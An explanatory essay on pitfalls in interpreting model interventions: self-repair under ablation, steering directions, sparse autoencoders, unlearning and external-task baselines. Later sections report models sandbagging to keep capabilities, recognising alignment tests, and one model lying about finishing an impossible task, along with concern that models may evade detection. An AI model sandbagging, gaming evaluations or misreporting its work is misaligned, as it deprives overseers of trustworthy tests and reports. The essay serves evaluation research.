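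To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. If $e(u)$ is the size of the change in output when they ablate head $u$ in the intact model, and $e(u\mid S)$ is its size when the main set $S$ is already missing, the head's score is

$$e(u\mid S)-e(u).$$

A head that has almost no effect in the intact model but a large one after the main heads are removed is probably a backup. Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be so inactive in the intact model that no measurement of it there can distinguish it from a useless head. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads but held the selected heads at their original outputs, the model's margin fell sharply,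 so the selected heads do compensate for the missing ones. The method works only if the researcher already knows which main heads to remove.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They gave four chat models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened the true-or-false signal in these neurons step by step and measured how much other parts of the model contributed. A component that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump, but most of them followed a straight line:

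$$E(\lambda)=E_0+\gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. The slope $\gamma$ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, and it was negative for 52 of them. A component with a negative slope counteracts the main neurons less as their signal weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron's contribution to the right verdict rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the main neurons' signal weakened and then reversed. What looks like a repair may therefore be the weakening of an opposing effect that was already present in the intact model.

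The evidence for this is good within limits. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, but all five strengths were within the range that occurs naturally, and the response levelled off beyond that range. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of components with negative slopes may be different in the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the "Mary and John" circuit followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal. This account fits poorly with the description of backups as dormant, and the disagreement is recent.

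Under either account, the score after an ablation reflects both the loss of the component and changes elsewhere in the model. To claim that a component doesn't matter, a researcher also has to ablate it together with likely backups and check whether the contributions of later components have changed.

### "The score moved as predicted, so the explanation is right"

If ablating three heads makes a model get names wrong, that does not by itself show that those heads handle names, because damage to many other parts of the model might have the same effect. Random directions are a partial control, and Gong and colleagues used a stricter one. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and change to the model's output. When they ablated these sets, their method identified the backups no better than chance. The backups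 therefore respond to the loss of particular heads and not just to a loss of performance.

A direction can also correspond to more than one thing. If a direction labelled "politeness" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one for agreeing with the user, pushing the activations 10 units along the first also moves them 6 units along the second. The model may then accept more false beliefs, and a researcher who expected politeness to have this effect would take the result as confirmation.

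The examples used to find a direction can cause such overlaps. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different formatting, such as brackets at the end. A classifier could partly separate the two groups by punctuation, so they made the formatting uniform. A steering vector built from the original prompts might have also picked up the difference in brackets.

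Some mechanisms are hard to tell apart even with clean data. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, gives the example of a model that tells people what it thinks is correct and one that tells them what they think is correct. Both give the same answer whenever the model and the person agree, so a test can separate them only on questions where they disagree, and evaluators may not know which questions those are.

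An intervention can also push activations outside the range in which the model normally works. With Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a researcher can calculate how far an ablation goes. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a true statement and $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the true and false versions, setting the activation to $v$ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{a-m}.$$

For a neuron with activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint $m$ is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda=-2$, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value, so this ablation exaggerates the signal for "false". Replacing the activation with the neuron's average over many texts, say 3, gives $\lambda=-0.5$. Both are standard ablations, but they could produce quite different scores. If the model fails only after the zero ablation, the failure may reveal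 little about what the neuron does in ordinary use.

Steering often has a visible effect only when it pushes activations beyond their natural range. One tutorial, for example, set a dog feature to nearly twice its largest observed activation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

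The next layers might resist a steering vector in the same way, so that only a very strong vector gets past them. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the layers' behaviour and needs direct tests on steering. The pattern also can't explain all self-repair, since it doesn't appear in GPT-2, which has the backup heads.

### Interpretable features and useful ones

If a feature's label is right, steering with that feature should have the effect the label describes. Sparse autoencoders whose features are easier to interpret might therefore be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 autoencoders for three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once).

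To measure interpretability, a judge model wrote a description of each feature from example texts and then predicted which other texts would activate it. To measure usefulness, Wang and colleagues used AxBench's steering score. They compared every pair of autoencoders and calculated Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable autoencoder also steers better, and $D$ is the number in which it steers worse, this is

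$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Without ties, this would mean that the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs of autoencoders, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability therefore predicts steering performance, but only weakly.

Wang and colleagues then tried to select the features that steer best. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens changed, and preferred features that caused a large change in either direction. These are the average steering scores, out of 2:

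| Selection method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Best earlier method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the best earlier method. The scores in the table give smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models, about 30% on average. Subtracting the earlier method's percentage gain over no selection from the new method's gain gives a number close to 52.52, so the published figure is probably a difference in percentage points.

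Interpretability didn't predict which autoencoders gained most from the selection. Its correlation with steering gain was −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067), so interpretable features don't guarantee a large improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective features. That goes further than the result supports, because they measured each gain as a percentage of the autoencoder's own starting score. An autoencoder that already steered well could end with the highest score and still have a small percentage gain.

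An autoencoder can also do well on its own training objective without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

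### "The model now fails the test, so the knowledge is gone"

Unlearning is further training or weight editing that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. The usual check is a test on that subject, which the model should now fail. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have generally found that much of the knowledge was still in the model. Asking in a different way could bring back correct answers, and so could a small amount of further training, sometimes on text that didn't contain the answers.

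An edit can stop a fact from reaching the output while leaving it stored in the weights. Components that suppress answers occur naturally. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work that found an attention head in GPT-2 small suppressing whatever word the model is about to predict. If unlearning strengthens such a component, the model will fail the test, but weakening the component again could restore the answers.

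The scoring method can also hide remaining knowledge. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" scores zero in free-form scoring, but log-likelihood scoring might show that it still gives the right answer the highest probability of the four options. A score near 25% on both would be better evidence of removal, though not conclusive.

In a recovery test, researchers try to bring back the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In an invented example, a model scores 70% on multiple-choice questions about viruses before unlearning and 26% afterwards, close to chance. Researchers then train it briefly on general biology texts that don't contain the answers, and its score rises to 62%. The same training raises the score of a similar model that never learned about viruses from 25% to only 30%. Learning from scratch can't explain the first model's much larger gain, so most of the knowledge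 must have survived the unlearning.

If attempts to recover the knowledge fail, someone with more computing power or a better method might still succeed. Anyone who claims the knowledge is gone therefore needs to state the limits of the attack they considered, such as 1,000 examples and a day of training.

Models can also fail tests on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing capabilities. Its behaviour depended strongly on the goals in its system prompt. A test used to decide whether to remove a capability gives a model a reason to hide it, so the finding is relevant to unlearning, although the evaluation didn't test it.

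### Tests that the model recognises

Good behaviour on a test is ambiguous if the model recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI published in the model's system card, one test gave the model an incentive to score below 50%. It scored 99.6%, so it showed almost no sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo Research rated the model's written awareness that it might be in an alignment test as moderate or higher. The figure was 0% in the control condition, which lacked the incentive. Some answers identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception.

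There are at least two explanations for the high score. The model may have no tendency to underperform, or it may behave well because it recognises the test. Errors made up 0.4% of the samples. Even if all of them fell in the 48% without clear signs of test awareness, the model would have answered about 99% of that group correctly. Test awareness that the model states openly therefore can't explain most of the good behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the incentive may have made the test look artificial.

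The same model lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Recognising one kind of test evidently didn't make it behave well in every test.

After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that much better behaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model reasons about its evaluators than when it shows no sign of doing so, though not every good result is suspicious.

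A researcher with access to the weights could investigate this by suppressing a direction associated with test awareness and measuring whether the behaviour gets worse. Self-repair and correlated directions can distort this experiment too. If the behaviour does not change, the model may still recognise the test by another route. If it gets worse, the intervention may have weakened honesty along with awareness.

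### The case for external tasks

Explanations of a model's internals, unlike task scores, can't be checked against a known right answer. A feature labelled "deception" with ten matching example texts can be persuasive and still be useless for detecting deception. Smith and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should test their methods on tasks that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compare them with simple alternatives. If sparse autoencoders are a large step forward, they should make something possible that was difficult before.

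Their task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

The simple alternative was a linear probe, a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the activations. Smith and colleagues had hoped that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would do better on new prompts because it had less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The results were the opposite:

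- The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, including on the new datasets and jailbreaks.
- A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data.
- A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. Because of these results and similar ones from other groups, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. It still found them useful for exploring data, and an autoencoder revealed the formatting differences between the two groups of prompts.

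Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at finding such accidental patterns. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to perform better, tried hard to find a strong alternative. They might have published the first, favourable results if they had not compared autoencoders with strong alternatives on an external task.

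Marks replied that the harmful-intent task tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few understandable concepts, rather than whether autoencoders describe a model correctly. He saw no strong reason to expect this improvement. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a classifier that works better on new prompts. He also doesn't count an ordinary probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier, so its success suggests that the task didn't require interpretability.

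A member of the DeepMind team answered that the decision rested on many disappointing results, not on this experiment alone. Detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and a method that does much worse than a probe that takes little compute has a problem whatever the reason. Another reader in the discussion with Marks suggested that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An autoencoder could then represent the model's concept correctly and still do worse than the probe at predicting the datasets' labels. A fairer test would be to predict what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse.

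The case for behavioural tests is stronger still for deployment. A company that wants a filter for harmful prompts needs one that works on new prompts, and the linear probe does, even if nobody knows which concepts it combines. If a steered model and a prompted model behave equally well in thorough, realistic tests, a correct theory of the steering vector doesn't make the steered model safer for users. Research on mechanisms also takes time and can be wrong, as the dispute about self-repair shows, so when time is limited, it may be better spent on more realistic tests.

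This argument depends on the tests covering the situations that matter. Tests usually cover them for a support chatbot with a narrow job and frequent monitoring, but may not cover a rare emergency, an attacker who can retrain the model, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In those cases, people need to predict behaviour they haven't observed, and a correct account of the mechanism could help. Such an account should predict results on new prompts before anyone runs them, so external tasks are also a good way to test explanations.

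### Matching claims to evidence

All the claims below need an ordinary comparison of scores with suitable controls. The right-hand column lists the further evidence each one needs.

| Claim about an intervention | Evidence needed beyond the task score |
|---|---|
| It changes a behaviour in general | Held-out prompts, which nobody used to design the intervention, with different wording, formats and situations |
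| The component it removes doesn't matter | Joint ablation with likely backups, several kinds of ablation, and measurements of how later components respond |
| The component normally causes the behaviour | Component-level causal tests within the natural range of activations, such as swapping activations between paired prompts, with controls that do equal damage |
| The direction represents the concept in its label | Held-out prompts that separate the concept from correlated cues such as formatting, and predictions made before the test |
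| The knowledge is gone | Recovery tests with new question forms and brief retraining, compared with a model that never had the knowledge |
| The improvement will last outside the test | Realistic held-out prompts, checks for signs of test awareness, and monitoring in actual use |
| The interpretability method is useful | Comparison with simple baselines, such as a prompt or a linear probe, developed with equal effort |
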